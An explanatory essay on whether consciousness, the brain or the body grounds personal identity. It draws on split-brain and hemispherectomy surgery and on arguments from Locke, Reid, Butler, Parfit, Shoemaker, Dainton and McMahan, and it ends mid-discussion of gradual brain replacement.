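# Whether brain, consciousness or body grounds personal identity, and what split-brain and brain-injury cases show

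## The questions, the divided brain and the operations

Philosophers of personal identity ask what makes someone the same individual over time, and what makes that individual one subject rather than several. Much of the argument relies on imaginary cases, but epilepsy surgery has supplied some real ones. Since the late 1930s, surgeons have treated certain severe seizures by cutting the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (Bayne, 2008) describes a typical test of such a "split-brain" patient. An experimenter shows her the word "key-ring" so that "key" falls in the left half of her view and "ring" in the right half. Asked what she sees, she reports only "ring", but with her left hand she may pick out a picture of a key and ignore pictures of a ring and of a key-ring. In daily life, the same patients drive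 and hold down jobs, and early researchers could find nothing wrong with them.

### Three questions about identity

The test raises the question of how many subjects are taking part in it. Ordinary talk about identity tends to confuse this question with two related ones.

A being persists over time if the earlier being and the later one are the same thing. Philosophers call this relation numerical identity, to distinguish it from mere similarity. An adult who points to a child in an old class photograph and says "that's me" is making a claim about persistence. So is a family that takes the patient leaving the operating theatre to be the one who went in.

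The counting question is how many people there are at a single moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* reports that some philosophers reject the obvious method, counting human organisms, in cases of split brains, multiple personality and conjoined twins. Elizabeth Schechter, who wrote the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on split brains (2017), asks whether the operation leaves one psychological being or two within one human animal, "sharing one body, one face, one voice".

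A person's sense of identity is a separate matter. It consists of the features she thinks make her who she is, such as her work or being a parent. Two people with the same traits may disagree about which traits are central, and a man who believes he is Napoleon may consider being an emperor his most central trait.

Suppose a man comes home after a head injury with a new temper and no interest in anything he used to love, and his wife says, "He is not the same person." She is talking about what sort of person he is, not claiming that someone else has taken his place. She still considers herself married to him, and she grieves because he has changed, which he could do only by continuing to exist. Bertrand Russell blurred this distinction when he introduced the question of life after death by asking in what sense a man "is the same person as he was yesterday".

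Character can also continue without the same person persisting. A machine might scan a woman and build an exact duplicate of her in the next booth. The duplicate would wake with the woman's character and apparent memories, and with the same idea of what matters most about herself, but she would have come into existence only a moment ago. The number of subjects might also change while the original person persists. For example, a patient could survive brain surgery as the same individual and afterwards share a skull with a second subject.

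Evidence that someone is the same person over time is different from what makes him the same person. A court may rightly convict a man because his fingerprints match, but his fingerprints do not make him the man who committed the crime. He could survive without fingers, and somebody else could have the same prints. Memory and a familiar face may be evidence of this kind, and the rival theories disagree about whether either is anything more.

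It is also better to ask when a past or future *being* of any sort is this person than to ask only about a past or future *person*. John Locke defined a person as a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself". Human beings in a permanent vegetative state have no mental life, so they are not persons by this definition. Asking only about persons would therefore leave them out, when whether someone could survive into that state should be an open question.

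Philosophers have mainly grounded a person's persistence in consciousness, the brain or the living body. Those who choose consciousness usually hold that a person lasts through psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character. Among those who choose the brain, Jeff McMahan holds in his embodied mind account that a person lasts as long as enough of the brain regions that sustain consciousness survive and keep working. Those who choose the living body are mostly animalists, who hold that each person is a human organism and persists as organisms do. A few philosophers doubt that persistence has a ground. Merricks holds that mental and physical continuity are evidence of persistence but do not always guarantee it.

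### Subjects and the kinds of unity

A subject of experience is whatever has experiences from a single first-person point of view. de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) use this idea to define subject unity in *Split-Brain*, a joint review by twelve researchers who set out to map their disagreements. A system has subject unity if all the experiences produced in it belong to one subject. A split brain lacks it if each hemisphere has its own conscious agent.

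The term comes from *What is the Unity of Consciousness?* (Bayne and Chalmers, 2003), which calls two experiences subject-unified when the same subject has both at the same time. All of a subject's experiences at a given time are therefore subject-unified by definition, which implies nothing about how many subjects there are. De Haan and colleagues' version is more helpful for counting subjects, because a brain or a body could fail to meet it.

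Experiences can also be unified in how they feel. When someone looks at a red book while her shoulder hurts, there is something it is like for her to see the book and feel the pain together, as well as something it is like to have each experience. Bayne and Chalmers call two experiences phenomenally unified when a single overall experience includes both in this way.

Access unity concerns how a subject can use the contents of experiences. A content is accessible if the subject can report it, reason with it and deliberately act on it. Two experiences with contents P and Q are access-unified only if the subject can access the conjunction, P *and* Q, and not just each content separately.

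An experiment George Sperling published in 1960 shows how the conjunction can fail, because viewers had access to any one row of a grid of letters but not to all the rows together. He flashed twelve letters, in three rows of four, for a quarter of a second. After the grid vanished, a tone indicated which row to report, and viewers got an average of 3.3 of the four letters right, whichever row it was. They didn't know in advance which row they would have to report, so about ten of the twelve letters must have been available when the tone sounded. Yet viewers who tried to report the whole grid managed only 4.5 letters.

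Bayne and Chalmers see no reason to conclude that the viewer's experience was disunified. Plausibly, there was something it was like to see the whole grid, whether the letters looked sharp or hazy, but the viewer could report only a few of them because of a bottleneck in processing. They allow that the viewer may instead have access to all the letters for an instant, and that reporting destroys that access. Still, the case as they describe it is coherent, which is enough to show that access unity can fail while phenomenal unity remains.

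It is much less clear whether the same thing happens in a split brain. Bayne himself later pointed out that Sperling's viewers said they had seen more than they could report, while split-brain patients do not say this. A bottleneck also fails to explain the key-ring test, in which the patient's left hand picks out a key but not a ring, even though a ring is no harder to pick out.

Bayne and Chalmers's unity thesis links phenomenal unity to the number of subjects. It holds that, necessarily, all the experiences a subject has at one time are unified. Someone who accepts the thesis and is convinced that one skull contains two separate overall experiences must conclude that it contains two subjects. But this conclusion depends on what counts as a subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) explains that Bayne takes a subject to be an animal of some sort.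 On that usage, the same skull would belong to one subject with a divided consciousness.

### The two hemispheres and what joins them

The upper and largest part of the brain consists of two hemispheres, each dealing mainly with the opposite side of the body and of the surrounding space. Both eyes send information from the left of the point of gaze to the right hemisphere, and information from the right to the left hemisphere. To reach only one hemisphere, an experimenter therefore flashes a picture off to one side, too briefly for the patient's eyes to move and bring it into the other half of the view. In the early tests the flash lasted about 250 milliseconds, according to *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020).

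Touch and hand control also cross over, so the right hemisphere mainly serves the left hand. The crossing is less complete higher up the limb, where both hemispheres have some control over the upper arm. De Haan and colleagues consider it unsettled how much one hemisphere alone can do with the hand on its own side. Speech depends on the left hemisphere in most people, which is why the patient in the key-ring test could name what appeared on the right. Some split-brain patients can also produce a little speech from the right hemisphere.

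Even in an intact brain, the hemispheres keep some independence. Brincat and Miller (2025), in *Cognitive independence and interactions between cerebral hemispheres*, review experiments in which people remembered objects better when half appeared on the left and half on the right than when all appeared on one side. This suggests that each hemisphere has a partly separate memory for objects and their locations. Recordings from both hemispheres of monkeys also show some independence. When the animals attended to a location, the strength of attention in the left and right visual cortex varied independently from trial to trial, but when they attended to a feature such as the tilt of a pattern, it rose and fell together on both sides. Tests on split-brain patients have to account for the separation already present in intact brains.

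The corpus callosum is the largest bundle of fibres joining the hemispheres. It contains about 200 million fibres, according to the medical reference StatPearls, and most connect matching regions on the two sides. Anatomists divide it from front to back into the rostrum, genu, body and splenium. The splenium carries visual and spatial information, among other kinds. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found no behavioural signs of disconnection even in patients who had kept only 1 cm of it.

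AnatomyZone's *Corpus Callosum* lists four smaller commissures, or bundles that cross the midline at a single level, as other routes between the two sides of the brain: the anterior, posterior, hippocampal and habenular commissures. Deeper structures beneath the cortex remain intact in all split-brain patients. One of them, the superior colliculus, combines visual information from both hemispheres and sends signals back to both. "Split brain" is therefore a loose name, because the surgery separates the cortex of the two hemispheres but leaves much of what lies below undivided.

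### What each operation cuts and leaves

Callosotomy cuts all or part of the corpus callosum. Both hemispheres stay alive and keep their connections to the body. Surgeons offer the operation, on the reasoning that seizures cross the brain mainly through the callosum, to patients whose seizures start on both sides or spread quickly from one side to the other, leaving no single spot to remove.

Corpus callosotomy relieves epilepsy more often than it cures it. Wu, Ou and colleagues (2023), in *Long‐term follow‐up seizure outcomes after corpus callosotomy*, pooled 49 studies with 1,644 patients and found that about 12% were free of all seizures after at least a year. Drop attacks, seizures that make a person suddenly fall, stopped in about 62%. Cutting the whole callosum stopped drop attacks in 72% of patients, against 57% when surgeons cut only the front part. Some surgeons still prefer the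 smaller cut because it spares the splenium, at the back, and may preserve more function.

In a commissurotomy, the surgeon cuts the callosum and also smaller connections such as the anterior commissure, the hippocampal commissure and the massa intermedia, a bridge between the two halves of the thalamus. Bayne considers the differences between commissurotomy and callosotomy patients slight. But some patients had surgery that falls between the two operations, and de Haan and colleagues suggest that differences in which connections survived may help explain why patients perform differently on the same test.

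Hemispherectomy treats another kind of epilepsy, in which one badly damaged hemisphere produces most or all of the seizures and the other appears healthy. The damage may come from a stroke around birth, a malformation, or Rasmussen encephalitis, a rare inflammation that usually attacks one side of the brain. In the classic operation, the surgeon removes the whole hemisphere except the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep inside it. *Functional hemispheric disconnection procedures for chronic epilepsy* (Schijns, Delev and colleagues, 2024) dates the first human cases to 1928, when Walter Dandy reported on five patients with brain tumours, one of whom lived another three and a half years. The first series of epilepsy patients followed in 1950.

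The operation controlled seizures well, but about 35% of patients worsened neurologically over the long term, according to *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy*. Some developed hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, up to ten years after surgery. In 1974 Theodore Rasmussen, a surgeon in Montreal, began to remove less tissue and disconnect more.

In a hemispherotomy, the surgeon removes little more tissue than is necessary to reach the deep fibres, then cuts the corpus callosum, the hippocampal commissure and the tracts that link the diseased hemisphere with the lower brain and spinal cord. In one widely used technique, the surgeon spares all the major arterial branches. The hemisphere stays in the skull with its blood supply but is disconnected from the other hemisphere and the body.

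*Treatment of pediatric epilepsy*, a review, describes a study of 457 children in which seizures stopped in 75% after the operation. Most patients with Rasmussen encephalitis can walk unaided after rehabilitation, though fine finger movement remains poor, and children and young adolescents can recover language even after surgery on the left hemisphere. People can evidently live and talk with one working hemisphere. But in many of these patients the disease began early in life and some functions had moved to the healthy hemisphere before surgery, so their recoveries are a weak guide to what an adult would keep after losing a healthy hemisphere.

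## Arguments for consciousness as the ground of identity

### The same man and the same person

Most versions of this view descend from John Locke's *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. Locke begins with things simpler than people. A lump of matter that loses one atom is no longer the same lump, but an oak remains the same oak as it grows from a sapling into a great tree and then loses its branches. It is the same oak because it has the same life, an organisation of parts that persists while its particles are replaced. So we need to know what kind of thing something is before we can ask whether it is still the same.

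Locke applied this to human beings by distinguishing "man" from "person", words that people usually treat as equivalent. A man is a living animal of a certain shape, and he remains the same man as long as the same life continues. Locke thought that people would still call a parrot a parrot if it could reason, and would still call a creature of human shape a man if it had no more reason than a cat. A person, as Locke defined the word, is aware of himself through consciousness, so Locke held that a person extends back in time as far as his consciousness of past thoughts and actions does.

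Locke then imagined a case in which the same man becomes a different person. The soul of a prince, carrying the prince's consciousness of his past life, enters the body of a cobbler whose own soul has just left. Locke wrote that everyone can see this would be the same person as the prince, accountable only for what the prince did. But he would still be the same man as the cobbler, and the neighbours would take him for the cobbler. The soul matters here only because it carries the prince's consciousness. Locke held that if the same consciousness could pass from one soul to another, the person would pass with it. He also allowed the opposite case, in which two consciousnesses with no access to each other use one body, one by day and the other by night. He thought they would be two persons, as distinct as Socrates and Plato.

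Locke cared about the difference because of responsibility. He called "person" a forensic term, used for assigning actions and their merit. A court may punish a man for what he did when drunk even if he remembers nothing of it, but Locke attributed this to the limits of human courts, which can prove the deed but not the lack of consciousness. He thought nobody would have to answer at the Last Judgement for something he knew nothing about. Derek Parfit (1984), who rebuilt Locke's theory in *Reasons and Persons*, could understand a reluctance to punish people for crimes they have forgotten. But he considered Locke's claim clearly false as an account of persistence, since people constantly forget things they have done, as he had forgotten putting on his shirt that morning.

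### Reid's officer and Butler's circle

Locke's critics took "consciousness" of the past to mean memory. They attacked the theory that a later person is the same as an earlier one if and only if the later one can remember something the earlier one experienced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal identity, it is uncertain whether Locke held this theory.

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid found a contradiction in the view that consciousness grounds personal identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* gives his example. A boy is flogged at school for robbing an orchard. He grows up to be an officer and captures an enemy standard in his first campaign, when he still remembers the flogging. Late in life, as a general, he remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging.

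The officer remembers what happened to the boy, so the memory theory implies that the officer is the boy. The general remembers what the officer did, so the general is the officer. Identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C), so the general is the boy. But the theory makes memory necessary for identity as well as sufficient, and the general remembers nothing of the boy's life, so the theory also implies that the general is not the boy.

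Locke held that someone who has irretrievably forgotten part of his life is the same man who lived it, but not the same person. This distinction does not resolve the case of the general. He is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, so the general must be the same person as the boy, yet Locke's answer implies that he is not. This contradiction concerns persons, so it remains even if all three are the same man.

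Nearly fifty years before Reid published his example, the English clergyman Joseph Butler objected in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736) that if consciousness of the past were necessary for identity, nobody would have existed at any moment he could not remember. His more lasting objection was that consciousness of personal identity "presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute" that identity, just as knowledge presupposes truth. Knowing that it is raining, for example, does not make it rain. Butler usually gets the credit for this argument, but Ayers points out that Leibniz had already made much the same point.

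Suppose an old woman seems to remember paying a library fine that a certain student paid fifty years ago. According to the memory theory, she is that student if she really remembers paying it. But people can vividly seem to remember things that never happened to them, and part of what makes a memory of paying the fine real is that the person remembering it actually paid. The test is therefore circular, because one would have to know whether the woman is the student before applying it. This problem affects only the claim that memory is enough for identity, so a philosopher could still hold that nobody survives the loss of all memory.

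Reid agreed with Butler. *Thomas Reid on personal identity* (Speaks, 2006) quotes Reid as holding that remembering an action lets him know for certain that he did it, but that it is absurd to suppose the memory made him the one who did it. For Reid, memory is like the fingerprints that help a court identify a criminal. Both concluded that a person is a single lasting substance, and Reid added that nothing more basic explains the person's persistence.

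### Overlapping chains

Later followers of Locke accepted that identity could not be simple memory, and they looked for a better relation. Parfit answers Reid by allowing memory to connect people indirectly. A person today has a direct memory connection to a person twenty years ago if the first can remember some of the second's experiences. The two have *continuity* of memory if an overlapping chain of direct connections links them. The general remembers a time when he remembered the flogging, so a chain of two links connects him to the boy, and he can be the boy without remembering the flogging. Joining two chains end to end makes a longer chain, so continuity is transitive, as identity must be.

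Parfit also counted more than memory as a direct psychological connection. Such a connection holds when someone remembers an experience, carries out an earlier intention, or keeps a belief, a desire or any other psychological feature. This deals with Butler's complaint about unremembered moments, because a woman who has forgotten an entire afternoon still has most of the beliefs and plans she had before it. Parfit thought the other connections might even be enough to preserve a person through complete amnesia. He wrote that he would rather have amnesia than surgery that gave him a quite different and obnoxious character.

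He then defined two relations. Psychological connectedness consists of particular direct psychological connections, and it comes in degrees. There might be several thousand connections between a person today and a person yesterday, or only one, which is too few to make them the same person. Parfit calls connectedness *strong* when there are enough connections. He admits that nobody can plausibly say exactly how many that is, but claims there are enough if the number over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly every actual person. If nearly everyone had at least 4,000 connections from one day to the next, 2,000 would be enough. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

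Strong connectedness cannot itself be identity, because it is not transitive and so fails Reid's test. Parfit was strongly connected to himself the day before, as he had been on each day of the previous twenty years, but he had few memories of experiences from twenty years earlier. He was linked to himself at that time only by the chain of day-to-day connections.

The chain also gives Parfit an answer to another of Reid's objections. Reid insisted that identity has no degrees, so nobody could be partly the same person and partly someone else. In an earlier paper, Parfit (1973) compared continuity to being related to someone. All of a woman's relatives are equally her relatives, although some are closer than others. Similarly, continuity either holds or does not, while the connectedness that makes it up varies in strength. The comparison works well for ordinary lives, in which each day's connections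 are far above the threshold. It is less convincing when someone loses most of her psychology overnight. The "at least half" rule sets an amount of connectedness that is enough but leaves open whether somewhat less would also be enough, and it is hard to believe that one memory more or less could decide whether she still exists.

### Quasi-memory

Chains of memories don't answer Butler's circularity objection, because every link presupposes identity. The usual repair comes from Sydney Shoemaker's *Persons and Their Pasts* (1970). Shoemaker began with the previous awareness condition, that a person can remember an event only if that same person was aware of it when it happened. He then described quasi-memory, a kind of knowledge that is like memory but meets a weaker condition. Someone *quasi-remembers* an event if her present state of mind corresponds, as a memory would, to someone's earlier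 experience of the event, not necessarily her own, and that experience caused her present state in an appropriate way.

Memory is therefore a special case of quasi-memory, in which the earlier experience was the rememberer's own. Shoemaker thought that in the actual world every quasi-memory is a memory, but exceptions are conceivable. Suppose surgeons could copy into a woman's brain the trace left by a meal that only her brother ate, so that she seemed to recall the taste from the inside. She would quasi-remember the meal without remembering it.

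A follower of Locke can now define identity through quasi-memory and avoid the circle. The old woman quasi-remembers paying the fine if her impression matches the student's experience and was caused by it. One can check both conditions without knowing whether she is the student.

The condition about causes is needed to exclude accidental matches. Parfit gives the example of a climber who falls and loses consciousness. A companion who shouted just before the fall later tells him what the words were. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but his impression comes from being told about it, so it is not a memory.

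Quasi-memory alone cannot ground identity, as the example of the meal shows, because a woman who has one of her brother's memories does not become her brother. Locke saw a version of this difficulty. He could find no reason why one thinking being might not seem to remember doing what another had done, and he relied on God's goodness to ensure that no one would suffer for another's actions because of such an error. Parfit's threshold answers the difficulty without appealing to God, since a single connection falls far short of strong connectedness. Both revisions are necessary, because quasi-memory removes the reference to identity from each connection, and the threshold prevents a few connections from counting as survival.

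Some philosophers think these newer accounts are still circular, and John McDowell has argued that they are open to an objection like Butler's. On one version of the objection, a memory from the inside presents an event as part of one's own past. The woman with her brother's memory would have the illusion of having eaten the meal, and we may be able to understand her state only by first understanding ordinary memory, which has identity built in. *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009) defends the newer accounts against McDowell by drawing on Annalisa Coliva's distinction between two ways in which a judgement can be immune to mistakes about whom it concerns. A simpler reply is that even if nobody could grasp the idea of quasi-memory without already having the idea of memory, it would not follow that the relation itself, a match between two states, one of which causes the other,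 contains any hidden fact about personal identity.

Neither repair would have satisfied Butler completely, because he also held that a person cannot be strictly the same if no substance continues. He argued that people call a tree the same after fifty years only in a loose and popular sense. Parfit replies that persons are more like nations. France exists, but not separately from its citizens and territory, and its existence consists in people living together there in certain ways. Parfit calls views of this type reductionist, because they take a person's identity over time to consist in more particular facts, which one can describe without mentioning that identity. The disagreement with Butler and Reid is then about whether a person must be something beyond these facts, and pointing out that quasi-memory is not circular does not settle that.

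### The stream of experience

Parfit's account concerns what someone remembers, believes, wants and intends. A philosopher could agree with Locke that consciousness grounds identity but think identity doesn't depend on these things, because experience has a continuity of its own. When a woman listens to a long note, each moment of the sound seems to flow into the next, and she could notice this even if she remembered nothing about her life. Gustafsson accordingly lists phenomenal connectedness, which links experiences as they are felt, separately from psychological connectedness.

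The philosopher Barry Dainton set out the best-known version of this view in 2008. He argues that within a brief span, a person experiences the contents of one moment together with those of the next. The first and last notes of a long melody are too far apart for her to experience together, but overlapping spans join them into a single stream of consciousness. Dainton's stream has the same structure as Parfit's chain, so it also avoids Reid's objection. Because its links are not memories, Butler's circularity objection does not arise in its original form.

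The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Dainton with the supporters of psychological continuity, but his view and Parfit's can give opposite answers. In a case from Bernard Williams, someone erases all of Charlie's memories and replaces them with apparent memories of Guy Fawkes's life. Suppose Charlie loses the rest of his psychology too, but stays awake throughout and hears an unbroken hum. On Parfit's account, Charlie is gone, because no strong psychological connections link him to the person who results. On Dainton's stream view, Charlie is still there, confused about who he is. Many people who imagine themselves in Charlie's place will find this hard to deny, especially if he has a constant toothache instead of hearing a hum. This intuition is the best reason to ground identity in the stream of consciousness rather than in memories and other psychological traits.

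Dreamless sleep is the obvious difficulty. If a person lasts only as long as her stream of experience, she stops existing when she stops dreaming, and someone new wakes up. The simple memory theory has the same problem, because nobody can remember any experience from dreamless sleep, and no chain of memories leads back to it either. Locke replied that a gap in consciousness raises doubts only about whether the same substance is thinking before and after. He held that the person is the same if her consciousness extends to what she experienced before the gap, and that sleeping in between makes her no more two persons than a change of clothes would. But this leaves it unclear whether the person existed while she slept without dreaming.

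Philosophers who ground identity in the contents of the mind can better explain how a person survives dreamless sleep. A sleeping woman still has most of her beliefs, and each belief she holds at midnight helps cause the same belief in the morning. Her psychology therefore continues even when she experiences nothing.

Dainton cannot use this answer, because a stored belief is not an experience. He appeals instead to the *capacity* for experience, which a sleeper keeps while she is unconscious. Her evening and morning capacities belong to one subject if using them without a break would have produced a single unbroken stream of consciousness. If she had stayed awake all night, one stream would have run from evening to morning, so she is the same subject even though she slept.

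It is less obvious that a patient under general anaesthesia keeps the capacity for experience. A loud noise will wake someone who is asleep, but no noise will wake a deeply anaesthetised patient. A defender can reply that the drug blocks the capacity without removing it, as a handbrake holds a car whose engine is in order. This seems reasonable, since the patient comes round when the drug wears off, without any repair to her brain. But it makes the view less appealing. Charlie's case was persuasive because it is hard to see how someone could stop being the subject of an experience while he is having it. An anaesthetised patient is not having an experience, and she persists through the operation because her brain remains in working order.

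### Copies

Reid also noticed that, on Locke's theory, if consciousness can pass from one thinking being to another, then "two or twenty intelligent beings may be the same person". Locke had opened his chapter by insisting that one thing cannot have two beginnings or be in two places at once, and it is difficult to see how he could have kept both claims.

Parfit developed the problem in a story about a machine called the Teletransporter. A traveller to Mars enters a cubicle on Earth and presses a button. A scanner records the exact state of all his cells while destroying his brain and body. The information goes by radio to Mars, where a machine builds a Replica out of new matter. The Replica seems to remember pressing the button and even has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some readers think the traveller has gone to Mars very fast, while others think he is dead and somebody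 exactly like him has taken over his life.

Whether the traveller survives on a psychological theory depends on what the theory allows as a cause of psychological continuity. Parfit distinguishes three versions of the Psychological Criterion. The Narrow version requires the normal cause, which involves the continued existence of the brain. The Wide version allows any reliable cause, and the Widest allows any cause. The Teletransporter is reliable, so the Replica is the traveller on both the Wide and Widest versions. Philosophers who accept psychological continuity disagree about similar cases. Shoemaker holds that a person could move to another body if someone copied the complete contents of her brain into a different brain, and Peter Unger denies it. The stream view may imply that the traveller dies. For three minutes, no brain has the capacity to produce his experiences, so he dies if that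 capacity must continue without a gap.

To support the wider versions, Parfit compares the Replica to a blind person with artificial eyes. Suppose a lens and a small computer send the same signals along her optic nerve as a natural eye would, and give her the same visual experiences. Even if seeing requires the normal cause, and she therefore does not really see, what she has would be just as good as seeing. Parfit thinks that psychological continuity with an unusual cause is likewise just as good as the ordinary kind.

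After many successful trips, the traveller uses a new scanner that does not destroy his body. His Replica appears on Mars as usual, but the scanner has damaged the traveller's heart, and he will die within a few days. He can talk to the Replica over an intercom, but if he pinches himself, the Replica feels nothing. This Replica was made in the same way as the earlier ones and is just as continuous with the man who entered the scanner. If that was enough to make an earlier Replica the traveller, it should be enough now. But the man on Earth is also continuous with the traveller. If both are the traveller, they are one man, and one man cannot both die within days and live for another forty years.

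Some philosophers accept both by saying that two people shared one body until the copying. They developed this solution for cases in which one brain is divided between two bodies. They have to accept that the number of people in the cubicle before the traveller presses the button depends on what the machine does afterwards.

Parfit's own criterion avoids the contradiction with a no-branching clause. A person today is the same as some past person only if no one else is psychologically continuous with that past person. The clause does not reintroduce the circularity Butler objected to, because applying it only requires counting the people who exist at one time. Someone who accepts the Wide version can then say that the traveller reaches Mars when the old scanner destroys his body. With the new scanner, two people are psychologically continuous with the traveller, so neither of them is him.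 This implies that the man who walked into the cubicle no longer exists, and that the man who walks out with his brain untouched came into existence a few minutes ago.

This is very hard to believe, because it means someone could end a healthy person's life by copying her brain, without harming her in any way. It also makes her survival depend on events that have no effect on her. If the radio signal gets lost on its way to Mars, no Replica appears and the man in the cubicle is the traveller after all. Parfit accepts such results partly because he thinks identity is not what matters in survival, and that having a Replica is about as good as living on. Anyone who disagrees with him has a strong reason to reject either the clause or the Wide version.

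The remaining option is to require the normal cause. On the Narrow version, the Replica is never the traveller, whichever scanner is used, and the man with the damaged heart is the one who pressed the button, as he believes. This makes the theory much less independent of the body. Parfit observes that the Narrow version agrees in most cases with the view that identity depends on the brain, since the normal cause of memory and character includes the brain's survival. Locke's prince could hardly wake up as the cobbler unless the transfer of a soul counts as a normal cause of memory. A defender of the Narrow version must still explain why the cause should matter so much when the resulting mind is exactly the same, the question that the example of the artificial eyes was meant to raise.

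Parfit includes the no-branching clause in the Narrow version too, because requiring the normal cause does not rule out branching. If surgeons could divide one brain between two bodies, each half might preserve the person's psychology in the normal way.

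## Arguments for the brain as the ground of identity

### Moving a brain to another body

In 1963 Sydney Shoemaker imagined surgeons putting the brain of a man called Brown into the body of a man called Robinson. The resulting patient, Brownson, looks like Robinson but remembers Brown's life and has Brown's character. According to *Sameness and the self*, philosophers and non-philosophers alike tend to judge that Brownson is Brown. Nobody would say this of a man who received Brown's liver, so the brain seems to matter to identity in a way other organs do not.

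McMahan (1995), in *The Metaphysics of Brain Death*, describes a version of the Brownson case in which the recipient's body belonged to the patient's identical twin. The patient wakes on one operating table and finds himself in his brother's body. His former body lies on another table, and may even be alive if it has received a new brainstem, the stalk at the base of the brain that controls breathing. McMahan concludes that a person and his organism are different things, since they can end up on different tables. Animalists have replies, but if the usual judgement about Brownson is correct, a person goes where his brain goes.

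It is less clear why Brown survives as Brownson, who has Brown's memories, beliefs and plans as well as his brain. A philosopher who thinks people persist through psychological continuity will say that Brownson is Brown because his mind continues Brown's, and that the brain matters only because it preserved that mind. To find out whether the brain matters in its own right, we need a case in which the brain survives but the memories, beliefs and plans do not.

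### Erasing a brain's contents

In 1970, Bernard Williams described such a case in two different ways. Oyowe (2009) retells both versions in *Embodied Minds*, a critical study of McMahan's theory. In one, a machine exchanges the mental contents of two people, A and B. A learns beforehand that one of the resulting people will get $100,000 and the other will be tortured. Thinking only of himself, he asks for the money to go to the person with B's body. Afterwards that person remembers making the choice and is very pleased with it. A and B seem to have swapped bodies, although neither brain has moved.

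In the other version, A hears only about his own side of the procedure. Someone tells him that he will be tortured, and that a machine will first replace his memories and character with somebody else's. Most people in his position would still fear the pain, and might think of losing their memories as a further misfortune. Yet the machine does the same thing to A's brain in both versions.

Oyowe objects that this version assumes its conclusion, because the man who announces the torture keeps telling A that it will happen to "you". In Oyowe's version, the man says that surgeons will replace A's brain and body parts, and that someone will then torture "you". A understands this just as easily and is just as frightened, although none of his original brain will be left.

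McMahan gives an example that avoids the problem with the pronoun. A man with early Alzheimer's disease learns that his body will suffer terrible injuries, without anaesthetic, after the disease has destroyed virtually all his memories and beliefs. McMahan thinks it would be rational for the man to have some fear of that pain. On Parfit's theory, he has no reason to fear it for his own sake, because by then he will have too few psychological connections from one day to the next to still exist.

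Parfit's theory also has the odd implication that a new subject comes into existence when the disease reduces the connections below the threshold. The damaged brain still produces experiences, and someone must be having them. If the original patient has gone, it must be someone new. It is much easier to believe that the same man is still there, with almost nothing left of his former mind. McMahan allows that the patient might instead cease to exist gradually, though this would mean giving up the assumption that a thing either exists or does not.

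The philosopher Thomas Nagel favoured the brain for a different reason. Northoff and Wagner explain his comparison with gold in *Personal Identity and Brain Identity*. People used the word "gold" long before chemists discovered what gold is, and Nagel thought people can likewise refer to themselves without knowing what they are. On his view, "I" refers to whatever underlies a person's experiences and carries their memories forward. He thought the brain was the best candidate, so he offered "I am my brain" as a hypothesis that later discoveries might overturn. If he is right, memory and character help us recognise a person, as colour helps us recognise gold, but they are not what makes someone that person.

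### The embodied mind account

McMahan's full theory, given in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), is that a person persists if and only if "enough of the same brain" continues to exist and function to be able to generate consciousness or mental activity, and there is no branching.

As Oyowe explains, this requires physical continuity, meaning that the matter of the relevant parts of the brain stays the same or changes only gradually, and functional continuity, meaning that the brain keeps its basic psychological capacities. Minimal functional continuity, which requires only that the brain keep the capacity for consciousness, is enough. McMahan doesn't require organisational continuity, the survival of the particular patterns of tissue that underlie someone's memories, beliefs and character. The Alzheimer's patient therefore survives until the disease destroys his capacity for consciousness.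 *Revisiting the argument from fetal potential* explains that the account also implies that each of us began to exist around the middle of pregnancy, when the foetus gained that capacity.

Like Dainton's capacity for experience, this capacity can go unused, so a person can survive a coma. McMahan also distinguishes what a brain can do in practice from what it can do in principle. The reticular formation, a system mainly in the brainstem, works like an on-off switch for consciousness. If an injury destroys it, doctors cannot currently restore consciousness. But the cerebral hemispheres may be intact, and they would produce the same mind again if someone could repair the switch. McMahan says the patient still exists in this case, although nobody can wake her. If the injury had instead destroyed her hemispheres and surgeons had replaced them with perfect duplicates, the person who woke up would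 be someone else.

The relevant parts of the brain are therefore those in which experiences and thoughts occur, which McMahan took to be certain areas of the hemispheres. *Withering Minds* comments that he identifies these areas only vaguely. The vagueness does little harm to the theory, since neuroscientists could fill in the details, but it makes difficult cases harder to decide.

Northoff and Wagner think that the capacity for consciousness is not enough to connect a person with her own past. They argue that someone who woke from dreamless sleep with no psychological continuity could not tell from the inside that she was the person who fell asleep. She would have to ask a neurologist to check whether she had the same brain. But this difficulty concerns her evidence for who she is. A woman who wakes with total amnesia may still be the same person as before, even if she may need a stranger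 to tell her who she is.

### Replacing a brain bit by bit

A theory that requires a person to keep the same brain has to allow some change in what the brain is made of, because if people could not survive the replacement of their brain proteins, nobody would live to the age of two. Labukt (2025), in *A Philosophical Metabolism Problem*, reports that brain proteins in mice and rats have an average half-life of about ten days. One study of human brains found that about 0.15% of the protein was replaced each hour, which gives a half-life of about twenty days.

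McMahan accepts gradual replacement but holds that nobody survives the sudden replacement of a whole brain. Parfit had already challenged this distinction. He supposed that all his brain cells had a fatal defect and that a surgeon could replace them with healthy copies. In Case One, the surgeon performs a hundred operations, each time removing a hundredth of the brain and inserting a replica of that part. In Case Two, he removes every part before inserting the replicas. Both procedures produce the same brain, with the same memories. Parfit could not believe that his survival depended on which one the surgeon chose.

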